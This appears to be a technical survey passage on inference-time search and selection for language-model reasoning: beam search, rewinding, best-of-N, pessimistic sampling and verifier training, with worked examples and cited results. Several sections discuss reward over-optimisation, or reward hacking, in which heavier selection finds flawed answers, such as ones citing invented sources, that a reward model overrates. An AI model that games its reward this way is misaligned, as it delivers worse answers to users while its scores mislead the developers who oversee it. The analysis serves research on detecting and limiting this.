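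*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search that uses no verifier until the answer is complete. The search ranks partial answers by their probability under the base model, which it estimates by drawing N next tokens from each partial answer. A rare token that happens to appear gets too high an estimate, so the search can keep it in place of the right one. Suppose the base model gives the right token a probability of 1/C at every step. On one constructed problem, the search then loses the right answer at least half the time if N is at most C²/16. If the search discards tokens that appear too seldom, an N nearly proportional to C is enough, for a fixed answer length and accuracy.

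That improvement requires a strong assumption. At every length t, the right partial answer has to be at least e^(κt) times as likely as any other, for some κ > 0. Two partial answers can differ only in their last token, so at step t the right token has to be at least e^(κt) times as likely as any alternative. For κ = 0.1, this is a factor of about 22,000 at step 100. Greedy decoding with exact probabilities would then find the answer without a reward model. The result is therefore mainly about how much work it takes to estimate probabilities from samples.

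### Returning to any earlier state

Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, ask which search strategy reaches a correct answer in the fewest steps. In their model, a state is a partial answer, and each step draws a new state from the base model's continuations of an earlier one. The algorithm can continue from any state it has already visited, which they call rewinding. Strategies in this model include Best-of-N, VGB and Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023), which expands partial solutions layer by layer and keeps the most promising ones.

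Let OPT(x) be the average number of steps that the best strategy needs to reach the goal from x. The optimal rule uses only this score:

1. Keep one current state x*, starting with the empty answer.
2. Draw a new state g from x*.
3. If OPT(g) is lower than OPT(x*), make g the current state. Otherwise, discard g and draw again from x*.

The states the rule visits form a single path, with discarded states one step off it. The rule never backtracks past the current state, although the model allows it.

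The proof that one central path is enough is by induction on the set of states the algorithm has seen, starting from the largest sets. Suppose that after any new discovery, the algorithm can continue optimally from a single state without returning to the others. Now let the algorithm draw from a state a until it discovers a new state g. If g is always the best place to continue, the algorithm moves forward from a and never needs the older states. If an older state b is sometimes better, then discovering g gained nothing, because the algorithm could already have continued from b with the same expected number of steps, so starting from b was optimal to begin with.

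A simple chain shows how much rewinding can reduce the sampling needed. The base model has to pass through n states in order. At each one, it moves to the next with probability 1/2 and otherwise enters a dead end. With rewinding, each move takes two attempts on average, so the algorithm needs 2n steps. Independent runs each succeed with probability 2^-n, so finding a good answer that way takes about 2^n runs. In the hundred-letter problem, the optimal rule redraws every c, as stepwise rejection sampling does with an exact verifier.

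Two partial answers can have the same V* but very different values of OPT. Suppose one needs a single further step that the base model gets right once in 1,024 attempts, and another needs ten further steps, each of which it gets right half the time. V* is 1/1,024 for both, but OPT is 1,024 for the first and 20 for the second. In the problem where beam search fails, OPT is 149 after a first bit of 0 and infinite after a 1, because no continuation of the 1 earns a reward of 1. The optimal rule discards the 1 and reaches an answer with reward 1 in 151 steps on average. Always following the partial answer with the best score is therefore right when the score is OPT, but can be wrong when it is V*.

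Azarmehr and colleagues give an algorithm that computes OPT exactly by working outwards from the goal, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths. Its running time is quadratic in the number of states, and a language model has far too many states to run it, so a practical search would have to use estimates.

### Noisy estimates of the remaining steps

In the first of two noise models, the algorithm can ask for OPT(s) as often as it likes, and each reply is the true number plus fresh random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale λ. The algorithm averages many replies, takes the median of several such averages, and changes its current state only if the new one is better by a clear margin. This caution costs little, because a rule that ignores improvements smaller than 1/2 needs at most twice the optimal number of steps. (The paper also requires the estimates to differ by 1/2, but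 they can each be off by 0.1, so its proof needs a smaller margin, such as 1/4.)

The total work, including the replies, is of order λ² · OPT · log OPT, where OPT is the value at the starting state. If the noise is instead proportional to the true number, with scale ε · OPT(s), the work is of order ε² · OPT³ · log OPT. Both are polynomial, but the constants are large. For λ = 1, each average in the proof uses 3,200 replies.

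Repeating the query helps only because each score has a new error. A trained verifier normally returns the same score for the same text, so querying it again gives no information about its error. The assumption of new errors better fits scores from fresh simulations.

For the second result, Azarmehr and colleagues prove that when an adversary chooses fixed errors, scores within a factor of 1±ε of OPT can leave every algorithm with an exponential search. Their counterexample is a tree with one goal leaf, where the base model moves from each state to a random neighbour, either its parent or one of its children. With 1,024 neighbours per state and a depth of 1,000, the optimal strategy takes about a million steps.

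The adversary hides the first ten levels of the path by giving all states at the same depth the same score. Further down, the scores show whether the algorithm has entered the right tenth-level branch, but they don't help locate it if the algorithm is in the wrong one. There are about 10^30 such branches, and the algorithm has to try a constant fraction of them to have a constant chance of success, even though every score is within 2 per cent of the true OPT.

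VGB, by contrast, reaches the target distribution in polynomial time even if an adversary makes every intermediate score wrong by a factor of 2. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerns errors in OPT, while VGB's concerns errors in V*. Moving ten levels closer to the goal changes OPT by only 1 per cent, so an error of 2 per cent can hide the change. Near the root of this tree, each step towards the goal multiplies V*, the base model's chance of reaching the goal in any feasible number of moves, by about 1,000, because a model that moves away is very unlikely to find its way back. A score within a factor of 2 of V* would therefore reveal which neighbour is closer. This makes accuracy within a constant factor a much stronger assumption for V* than for OPT.

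The goals also differ, since VGB has to produce correct answers in the right proportions, while the rewinding algorithm can return the same correct answer every time.

### Tests on number puzzles and crosswords

With estimated scores, the optimal rule could move to an overrated state and never leave it. In their experiments, Azarmehr and colleagues therefore pick instead among all the states seen so far, with probability proportional to exp(−estimate). GPT-4 proposes the next steps and judges how promising each partial solution is.

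The main test is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. On 100 relatively hard games, Tree of Thoughts solved 74 per cent and used an average of 19,200 tokens per game. The new method solved 81 per cent with an average of 15,300 tokens. It ran twice on each game, for up to 15 iterations per run, and a game counted as solved if either run succeeded. With up to 10 iterations, it solved 78 per cent.

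A gap of seven games in 100 is only about 1.2 standard errors if the two results are independent. The new method can also stop as soon as it finds a solution, while Tree of Thoughts has to complete each layer, which may explain part of the token savings. Neither the optimality theorem nor the noise results cover the rule the experiments use.

The new method solved three of 20 small crosswords, again using fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts, which solved one. The Tree of Thoughts results came from another paper and were for a shortened version with 20 search steps instead of the usual 100.

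### Why a wider search can do worse

The more candidates a search considers, the more likely it is to find one that the verifier badly overrates. Suppose that 20 per cent of candidate steps are right and score 0.8, 1 per cent are wrong but score 0.95, and the rest are wrong and score 0.1. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate picks a right step 83 per cent of the time with 16 candidates, but only 28 per cent of the time with 128. Choosing at random among many candidates, in proportion to their scores, gives a right step about 64 per cent of the time. Adding more candidates doesn't lower that rate, because overrated steps remain a small share of the total.

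Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how beam search changes as the beam widens. They trained two kinds of verifier, a value model that approximates V* and a step-correctness model that predicts whether the latest step is right. The search kept b partial answers and drew eight continuations of each. They compared it with drawing b independent answers from the base model, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of the b answers was correct.

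The table shows results for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH competition problems, which have five levels of difficulty. Each entry is the percentage of problems that beam search solved minus the percentage that independent sampling solved.

| Verifier and number of answers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 answer | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
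| Value model, 32 answers | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Step-correctness model, 1 answer | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Step-correctness model, 32 answers | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Beam search helps when it returns one answer but falls behind when it returns 32, even though it generates roughly eight times as much text per answer. With the value model, it falls furthest behind on the hardest problems. The gap also widened on unfamiliar problems. When the training data left out level 5, the value model's deficit on that level at 32 answers grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

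To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed the candidates in each round several times and counted a candidate as viable if any completion was correct. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches with the value model, at least one round had viable candidates and the search dropped them all. Counting the problems with at least one correct answer may also contribute to the gap, because this measure favours varied answers, and answers from one beam search can share long openings that independent answers don't. For a user who can't check finished answers, this count is only an upper limit on performance.

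One remedy is to make the selection partly random. Yu and colleagues drew the survivors with probabilities proportional to exp(score/temperature). On MATH, this raised the share of rounds in which a viable candidate survived by 2.8 percentage points at a temperature of 0.1 and by 6.1 points at a temperature of 10. The value model is trained on labels of 0 and 1, and at a temperature of 10 a candidate with score 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as one with score 0. Almost uniformly random selection therefore did better than following the verifier's ranking. The test covered only single rounds of selection, so it doesn't show how many more problems a whole search would solve.

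The follow-up by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, uses a value model that also represents its uncertainty through ten components, whose predictions should differ most on text unlike the training data. The search chooses each survivor by combining the components at random and keeping the candidate with the highest combined score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B solved the following percentages.

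| Answers | Independent sampling | Ordinary beam search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

The new search avoids most of the loss with 16 answers but gives up some of the gain with one. Yu and colleagues found the search ineffective on the harder MATH problems, because the value model was too inaccurate.

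Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a formula for how many candidates are useful. They assume one right candidate, whose quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, and give every score an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of n−1 wrong candidates then gains about σ · √(2 log(n−1)), which is less than Δ as long as n is below

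1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

This limit is 16 candidates for Δ = 2.33σ and 91 for Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that only one candidate is right, no matter how many the search draws. In practice, drawing more candidates usually produces more right ones. With errors of this kind, each right candidate is more likely to come top than each wrong one, so picking the highest score can't be worse than picking at random. A wider search can do worse than the unguided model only if the verifier systematically overrates some wrong steps, like the 1 per cent in the example above.

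Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions. With a trained step verifier, going from a single candidate to a beam of width 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Ranking candidates by the model's own confidence in the text left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points. The larger drop is uncertain, since that model's accuracy had a standard error of 3.4 points at width 4. Wider beams required too much compute to test, so the experiments don't show where the trained verifier would stop helping.

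*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree searches, including beam search, did no better than best-of-N despite using more computation. The verifier became less reliable at later steps. The tree search with the best average rank used only the scores of finished answers, not partial ones.

Later methods try to account for the verifier's errors during the search. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, estimate the uncertainty of a score by randomly switching off parts of the verifier's network and measuring how much the score varies. They prove that, in their model, regret grows linearly under standard search but can grow more slowly under a strategy that uses the uncertainty. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026)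 uses a maximin rule, which looks for the choice that does best under the worst plausible errors in the scores.

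## When the score of the finished answer is also wrong

A proof checker can grade a finished proof exactly, but most tasks have no such checker. To judge whether a reply is helpful, developers train a reward model on human preferences and use its score r̂(y) in place of the true reward r(y), which they can't compute. Backtracking and particle filtering can correct for wrong scores of partial answers but not for errors in r̂, because they converge to the distribution that r̂ defines.

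### Better scores, worse answers

Best-of-N shows the problem most simply. Suppose 89.9 per cent of the base model's answers are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.4, and 10 per cent are good, with a true reward of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 per cent are flawed, for example because they cite invented sources, and have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the flawed ones a 1.

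| N | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 39 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Increasing N mainly raises the chance of finding a good answer up to 39 candidates, and a flawed one beyond that. At 1,000 candidates, the result is worse than a single answer drawn without selection. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't notice the decline. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

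### A limit for every selection rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any procedure can come to the best true reward when it sees only the base model and r̂. They measure the reward model's error by its mean square over the base model's answers,

ε² = E_π_ref[(r̂(y) − r(y))²],

which is 0.001 in the example. They compare the procedure with some better distribution of answers, ρ, such as the base model restricted to good answers. The regret is the average true reward under ρ minus the average true reward of the procedure's output. What matters about ρ is its average coverage,

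C = E_ρ[ρ(y)/π_ref(y)],

which is 10 for the good answers in the example, since they make up a tenth of the base model's output. Whole-answer coverage takes the largest value of such a ratio instead of the average.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any procedure and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, some combination of true reward, reward model and ρ leads to a regret of at least ¼ · √C · ε. A simple example shows where this expression comes from. Suppose the base model's answers fall into C groups of equal probability, and the reward model gives all answers the same score. In one hidden group, the true reward is higher than the score by √C · ε, and elsewhere the two are equal. The mean squared error is then C · ε²/C = ε², and the base model restricted to the hidden group has coverage C. The scores don't depend on which group is hidden, so for at least one choice of hidden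 group, the procedure returns an answer from that group with probability at most 1/C. Its regret is then at least √C · ε · (1 − 1/C). With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.099, however much computation the procedure uses.

### What best-of-N achieves

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is well above C, the regret is at most of order

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε,

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that none of the N candidates is as good as a typical answer from ρ. The second covers over-optimisation. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it has drawn it, so no answer is more than N times as likely in its output as under the base model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the chosen answer is then at most √N · ε.

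The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. With the best N, the bound is of order (R · C · ε² · log(R/ε))^(1/3), so it shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the limit for all procedures shrinks as ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring the other factors, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues also give problems on which best-of-N does this badly for every choice of N, so a better proof could not lower the bound to the limit for all procedures.

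Best-of-N reaches the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if the largest value of ρ(y)/π_ref(y) is close to its average. The first term of the bound then falls exponentially in N, so an N slightly above C is enough, and the second term stays small. With rewards of 0 or 1, this condition holds if ρ is the base model restricted to correct answers, because every correct answer then has the same ratio. With graded rewards, a few answers may have a very large ratio while the average stays moderate, and best-of-N may then need so many candidates that it over-optimises.

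### Pessimism

Best-of-N uses the same number, N, to set both its computing budget and how strongly it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from

π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and the threshold λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers that score below λ get probability 0, and above it the weight grows in proportion to the excess. This distribution maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times half the χ² divergence from the base model. The procedure estimates λ from N draws and then uses rejection sampling.

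For β = 0.01 in the example, λ is about 0.80. A good answer gets a weight of 9.8 and a flawed one a weight of 19.8, so only 2 per cent of the output is flawed. The average true reward is 0.88, compared with 0.86 for best-of-N at its best N. A larger N makes the sample follow this weighted distribution more closely without changing the distribution itself.

The regret bound is of order √C · ε + β · C + ε²/β. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C · ε, which matches the limit for all procedures up to a constant factor. This choice requires about √C · R/ε draws, up to logarithmic factors. On some problems, every procedure that uses fewer than about 1/ε draws has a regret of order 1/N, so this dependence on ε is also the best possible. However, the user has to choose β without knowing ε or C.

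The target distribution of most alignment training, π_ref · exp(r̂/β), is more sensitive to errors in r̂. Its weights grow exponentially with the score, so it can raise the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of up to exp(R/β) over the base model. In the example, the linear weights keep the true reward above 0.8 for β between about 0.001 and 0.063. The exponential weights do so only between about 0.04 and 0.13, and at β = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of their output is flawed. Huang and colleagues point out that on some problems the exponential form cannot reach the optimal bound at any β.

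In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of pessimism depended on the reward model. When Phi-3-Mini answered GSM8K problems, best-of-N with 8,192 candidates and a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the base model, while pessimism left it about unchanged. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and pessimism raised it by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. They suspect this is because these tasks have 0-or-1 rewards, for which their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal. The comparison also favours pessimism, since they used the best β but fixed N at a value that encourages over-optimisation.

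### Judging by wins

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the claim that best-of-N is suboptimal in the settings that matter in practice. They note that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote. They trace the gap between theory and practice to the measures used in the theory. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so no one observes a numerical true reward. Multiplying all scores by ten also changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-N picks.

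They therefore measure quality by the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer beats a fresh sample from the base model, counting a tie as half. They measure reward-model error by ε_pw, how often r̂ and r disagree about which of two base-model answers is better, counting it as half a disagreement if only one of them gives a tie. In the example, r̂ and r disagree when exactly one of the two answers is flawed, so ε_pw is about 0.002.

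Under these measures, the regret of best-of-N is at most of order

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + the part of ρ that N draws can't reproduce.

If the average coverage is C, the second term is at most about C/N, again up to a logarithmic factor. Choosing the best N gives a regret of order √(C · ε_pw). Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound for all procedures that matches their general upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a tuned N is close to optimal.

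The two papers are consistent with each other. In the problems that separate best-of-N from the pessimistic method, a few rare answers have a much higher true reward than the rest. Missing them lowers the average reward a lot but the win rate only a little, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ε_pw doesn't guarantee a small regret in average reward. The win rate suits a chatbot whose developers care how often users prefer its replies. It is a poor measure when one answer in a thousand can do serious damage, since that answer counts as a single loss.

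Best-of-N can still over-optimise under the new measure. In the example, the win rate rises to 0.91 at 39 candidates and falls to 0.35 at 1,000. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than pessimism, which is to draw N answers and return a random one from the N/M with the highest scores. No answer can then become more than about M times as likely as under the base model, however large N is. The regret is at most of order M · ε_pw, plus the part of ρ that M draws can't reproduce, plus 1/N. With M = 10 and many draws, about 1 per cent of the output in the example is flawed and the true reward is 0.89. Sriraman and Block prove that the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues can be worse than theirs by any factor when the goal is to win comparisons. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N isn't a concern, because their method also has a parameter to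 tune.

### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the right degree of caution depends on how the scores for a prompt are distributed near their maximum. It scales scores to between 0 and 1 and models the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). About one answer in ten billion scores above 0.9 when κ = 0.1, compared with 79 per cent when κ = 10. The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed, although the term usually refers to rare extreme values.

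Their analysis compares upper bounds on regret for exponential and linear weights. The bound for exponential weights is lower when high scores are rare, because they put more weight on the few promising answers, but higher when high scores are common, because they then add more distortion than improvement. The two bounds may be loose by different amounts, so they don't prove which method has lower regret.

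Best-of-Tails estimates κ from the top scores of each prompt's candidates and uses it to choose a weighting between the two extremes. Hsu and colleagues tested it with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with a smaller model on human-preference data, for N up to 1,024. They report that true reward eventually fell as N grew under best-of-N and exponential weights, and stopped improving early under linear weights. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached a higher true reward than linear weights. They acknowledge that the estimate of κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates, and that the formula that turns it into a weighting is a rule of thumb.

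The linear weights in their analysis are also weaker than those of Huang and colleagues, because they have no threshold λ. Even at their most aggressive, these weights only multiply each answer's probability by its score. In the flawed-answer example, they give a true reward of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for the version with a threshold. Leaving out the threshold therefore causes some of the excessive caution that they attribute to pessimism.

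These papers do agree that N should not be the only control on over-optimisation. None of their methods can be used to determine from the scores whether a high score is deserved.

### The ceiling for yes-or-no tests

A test that accepts or rejects each answer is easier to analyse. Let p be the base model's success rate, T the share of correct answers that the test accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the sampler draws answers until the test accepts one, that answer is correct with probability

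T · p/(T · p + F · (1 − p)).

This expression doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe it as an upper limit that no amount of computation can raise.

Suppose a test accepts every correct program and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the base model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, 83 per cent of accepted programs are correct. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, only 17 per cent are. For 99 per cent of accepted programs to be correct in the second case, the test could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong programs.

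With a fixed budget of N attempts, the chance of returning a correct program is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the test accepts at least one of them. The table shows this chance for the harder problem.

| Attempts | Imperfect test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 16.8% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 16.8% | almost 100% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the loss from wrongly accepted answers is at most N · F, so a faulty test can look nearly perfect in a small trial.

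Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on accuracy from repeated attempts on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether a program was correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

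They also accounted for the harm done by wrong answers. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only when it is correct more than 80 per cent of the time. In the example above, that holds for the easier problem but not the harder one. Easy problems tend to produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where accepted programs are often wrong. With this ratio of harm to benefit, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they examined. At lower ratios, it was much higher for some models.

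### Graded scores and the slope at the origin

A graded score becomes a yes-or-no test once the user sets a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both T and F, and the curve of T against F is called the ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that for a given question, this curve and the success rate p together determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and rejection sampling. If T shrinks to 0 along with F and the curve is smooth near the origin, both methods approach the same limit as computation grows,

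k · p/(k · p + 1 − p),

where k is the slope of the curve at the origin. For p = 0.2, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 71 per cent and a slope of 100 gives 96 per cent. If some threshold excludes every wrong answer and still accepts some correct ones, the limit is 100 per cent.

The accuracy of best-of-N can fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is not concave. The curve is concave if answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct. The flawed answers in the first example violate this condition. If only good answers count as correct, every answer with the top score is wrong, so the curve's slope at the origin is 0 and accuracy approaches 0 as N grows.

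The slope of the ROC curve at the origin depends on the highest scores, which a few draws rarely include. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at small N is consistent with accuracy approaching either 0 or 1 as N grows. In their test on GSM8K with answers from Qwen3-1.7B, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low budgets and differed only at higher ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyzes the lost reward using both the ROC curve and coverage.

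### What step-level procedures inherit

Suppose a user runs VGB, the backtracking sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues, to convergence on the flawed-answer example, with weights exp(r̂/β) and β = 0.01. The average true reward is 0.004, compared with 0.86 for best-of-N with 39 candidates. VGB does worse here because it samples more closely from the target distribution.

The same holds for yes-or-no tests. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the score is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for others, the KL-regularised target approaches the base model restricted to accepted answers as β goes to 0. A sampler that reaches this target returns correct answers at exactly the ceiling rate. Step-level guidance can greatly reduce the computation needed to find accepted answers, but 83 per cent of them are still wrong on the harder programming problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for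 Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in practice, with a gap between automatic and manual grading that persisted at every sample size tested, both for methods that select whole solutions and for those that guide single steps.

Step-level procedures can also exploit much rarer errors than best-of-N can. Best-of-N with 1,000 candidates is unlikely to find a flaw that appears in one base-model answer in 10^17. In the hundred-letter problem, stepwise reweighting produces answers about that rare after generating only about 150 letters. If a reward model gave its top score to equally rare but worthless answers, a process verifier that accurately predicted r̂ would lead the sampler to them. A small computing budget limits over-optimisation in best-of-N but not necessarily in step-level procedures, so the target itself has to limit it.

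In principle, the procedures in the earlier sections can sample from the pessimistic distribution of Huang and colleagues. They accept any non-negative final reward, and max(0, r̂(y) − λ) gives that distribution. The user can choose λ freely, but each choice determines β, which is the base model's average of this reward. When high scores are very rare, that average is hard to estimate, so the user wouldn't know how cautious the sampler is. The process verifier would also have to predict the new reward instead of r̂.

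Even then, the limit of order √C · ε remains. If the process verifier's scores depend only on r̂ and the base model, then in the construction with C groups they are the same whichever group has the higher true reward. The output of any procedure that uses these scores is therefore the same too, whether it backtracks, resamples or searches. Knowing the base model's exact probabilities wouldn't help. To do better, the procedure needs other information about the true reward, such as exact checks of a few finished answers or a process verifier trained on people's judgements of individual steps.

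## Training a verifier that meets the conditions

The guarantees for backtracking and particle filtering assume a bound on the verifier's error. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open the question of when ordinary training produces a verifier that satisfies that bound. The main difficulty is that training examples usually come from the base model, and when few of them succeed, they contain little information about the ratios that samplers need.

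### Fitting scores to completed answers

The standard recipe is Monte Carlo regression. A developer draws complete answers from the base model, computes their rewards and, for every length h, fits a function V̂ that minimises the average of

(V̂(s_h) − τ(y))²,

where s_h is the first h steps of the answer y. One complete answer therefore provides a training example at every length. With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, the best fit is the average reward of all answers that begin with s_h, which is V*(s_h). *AutoPSV* (2024) states this result for verifiers that predict whether the final answer will be correct. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) instead labels each step with the percentage of correct completions that follow it. Such labels take more computation but are less noisy.

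More data reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't fix errors that arise because the network can't represent V* or training doesn't find the best fit. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task to produce this kind of error. At many positions, the true value depends on whether a count is odd or even, which gradient descent is known to struggle to learn. At other positions, the text reveals the answer. The trained verifier therefore tends to recognise a bad step late, like the delayed verifier in the coin-flip problem. VGB found a rewarded answer in less time than stepwise reweighting, and its advantage grew with answer length.

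### When successes are rare

If the base model completes a partial answer correctly with probability p, the success rate over n completions has a relative standard error of

√((1−p)/(n·p)).

For the standard error to be half of p, n has to be about 4/p when p is small. That is about 400 completions if p is 1 per cent, and about 4 million if p is one in a million. Even then, the developer sees only four successes on average, and about 2 per cent of the estimates are exactly 0. If a partial answer that can succeed gets a score of 0, the ratio V*/V̂ is infinite and VGB can never enter that branch.

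A regression needs fewer completions per partial answer because it pools data from similar ones. But it can't learn from successes that aren't in the data. In the hundred-letter problem, a training set of a billion answers has only about a 2.5 in a billion chance of containing one without a c. The training labels would almost certainly all be 0, so the regression would score every partial answer 0. The verifier would be useless, even though its mean squared error over the base model's drafts would be below 3 × 10^-18 at every length.

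Squared error, like an additive bound, depends on the difference between the predicted and true values, not their ratio. Predicting 0.001 when the true value is 0.01 is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.00008 to the squared error. Predicting 0.6 instead of 0.5 is wrong by a factor of 1.2 but adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalizes the two errors more equally, by about 0.014 and 0.020. But it still averages over the base model's drafts instead of the target's.

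### How small the squared error has to be

For rewards of 0 or 1, a short calculation shows when regression on the base model's drafts is good enough. Let e be the root-mean-square error of V̂ at some length, measured over those drafts, and suppose that V̂ is never negative. As in the repair for additive error, add a constant to every score, here c·Z with c > 0. The mean score is then at most (1+c)·Z + e, so the overestimation average is at most

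1 + c + e/Z.

For underestimation, the new score is never below c·Z, so V*/V̂ after the adjustment is at most 1 + |V* − V̂|/(c·Z), with the old V̂ on the right. An average over the target is an average over the base model with weights V*/Z. Since V* is at most 1, its mean square is at most Z, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the underestimation average by

1 + e/(c · Z^(3/2)).

With c = 1/2 and e = Z^(3/2)/4, both averages are at most 1.75, so the adjusted verifier satisfies the average-case condition with ε_V = 0.75. This requires a root-mean-square error of 0.008 if the base model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and 0.00025 if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

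If V* is a weighted sum of d known features, a least-squares fit to n answers has a mean squared error of at most about d/(4n) for large n, so 4d/Z³ answers are enough. For a thousand features, that is 4 million answers at a success rate Z of 10 per cent and 4 billion at 1 per cent. The bound may be far from tight, but it explains why a developer wouldn't train a verifier for a single prompt, because whole-answer rejection finds a correct answer in 10 or 100 attempts on average at these success rates.

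Training a verifier is worthwhile when it generalizes to many prompts, but its average error across those prompts can be low even if it fails on the hard ones. For example, if a prompt has a success rate of one in a thousand, a verifier that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of at most 0.001 on that prompt, so this failure barely affects the average over all prompts.

### Training on one step at a time

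Soft reinforcement learning methods fit each score to the average score one step later, which controls one-step error. Zhu and Lu point out that Monte Carlo regression is better suited to bounds on the ratio V̂/V*.

One-step training can need far less data. In the hundred-letter problem, each letter has a 2/3 chance of not being a c, so the value of the empty answer is 2/3 multiplied by itself over a hundred letters, or (2/3)^100. If a developer estimates each of the hundred factors from 200 draws, their product has a relative standard error of about one half. That takes 20,000 letters, while a direct estimate of the same accuracy takes 1.6 × 10^18 complete answers. The comparison assumes that all c-free drafts of the same length have the same value and that the developer already has such drafts to extend. Errors in the same direction would also compound along the answer.

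A loss that squares the difference between V̂(s) and the score of one sampled continuation penalises the natural variation between continuations along with the verifier's error. Drawing two independent continuations and multiplying the differences between V̂(s) and each score removes this bias. Zhu and Lu suggest that such double sampling could also turn Monte Carlo regression into a method that controls one-step error.

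Another option in the survey is to train a classifier to tell whether a partial answer s came from the target or the base model. With equal numbers of examples from each, the correct odds that s came from the target are π*(s)/π_ref(s), which equals V*(s)/Z. The classifier therefore estimates this ratio directly, and it trains on the partial answers that matter most to a sampler. When rewards are 0 or 1, the base model's correct answers are draws from the target, but on hard prompts there may be too few to train on.

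### Labels that measure correctness

Some verifiers learn from judgements of each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how Lightman and colleagues had people mark whether each reasoning step was correct and trained a verifier to predict those marks. This improved performance by about 8 per cent compared with training on final answers. Marking steps by hand takes substantial effort, so other methods use automatic labels. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates precise step labels from planning problems, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distils a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions into a dedicated verifier.

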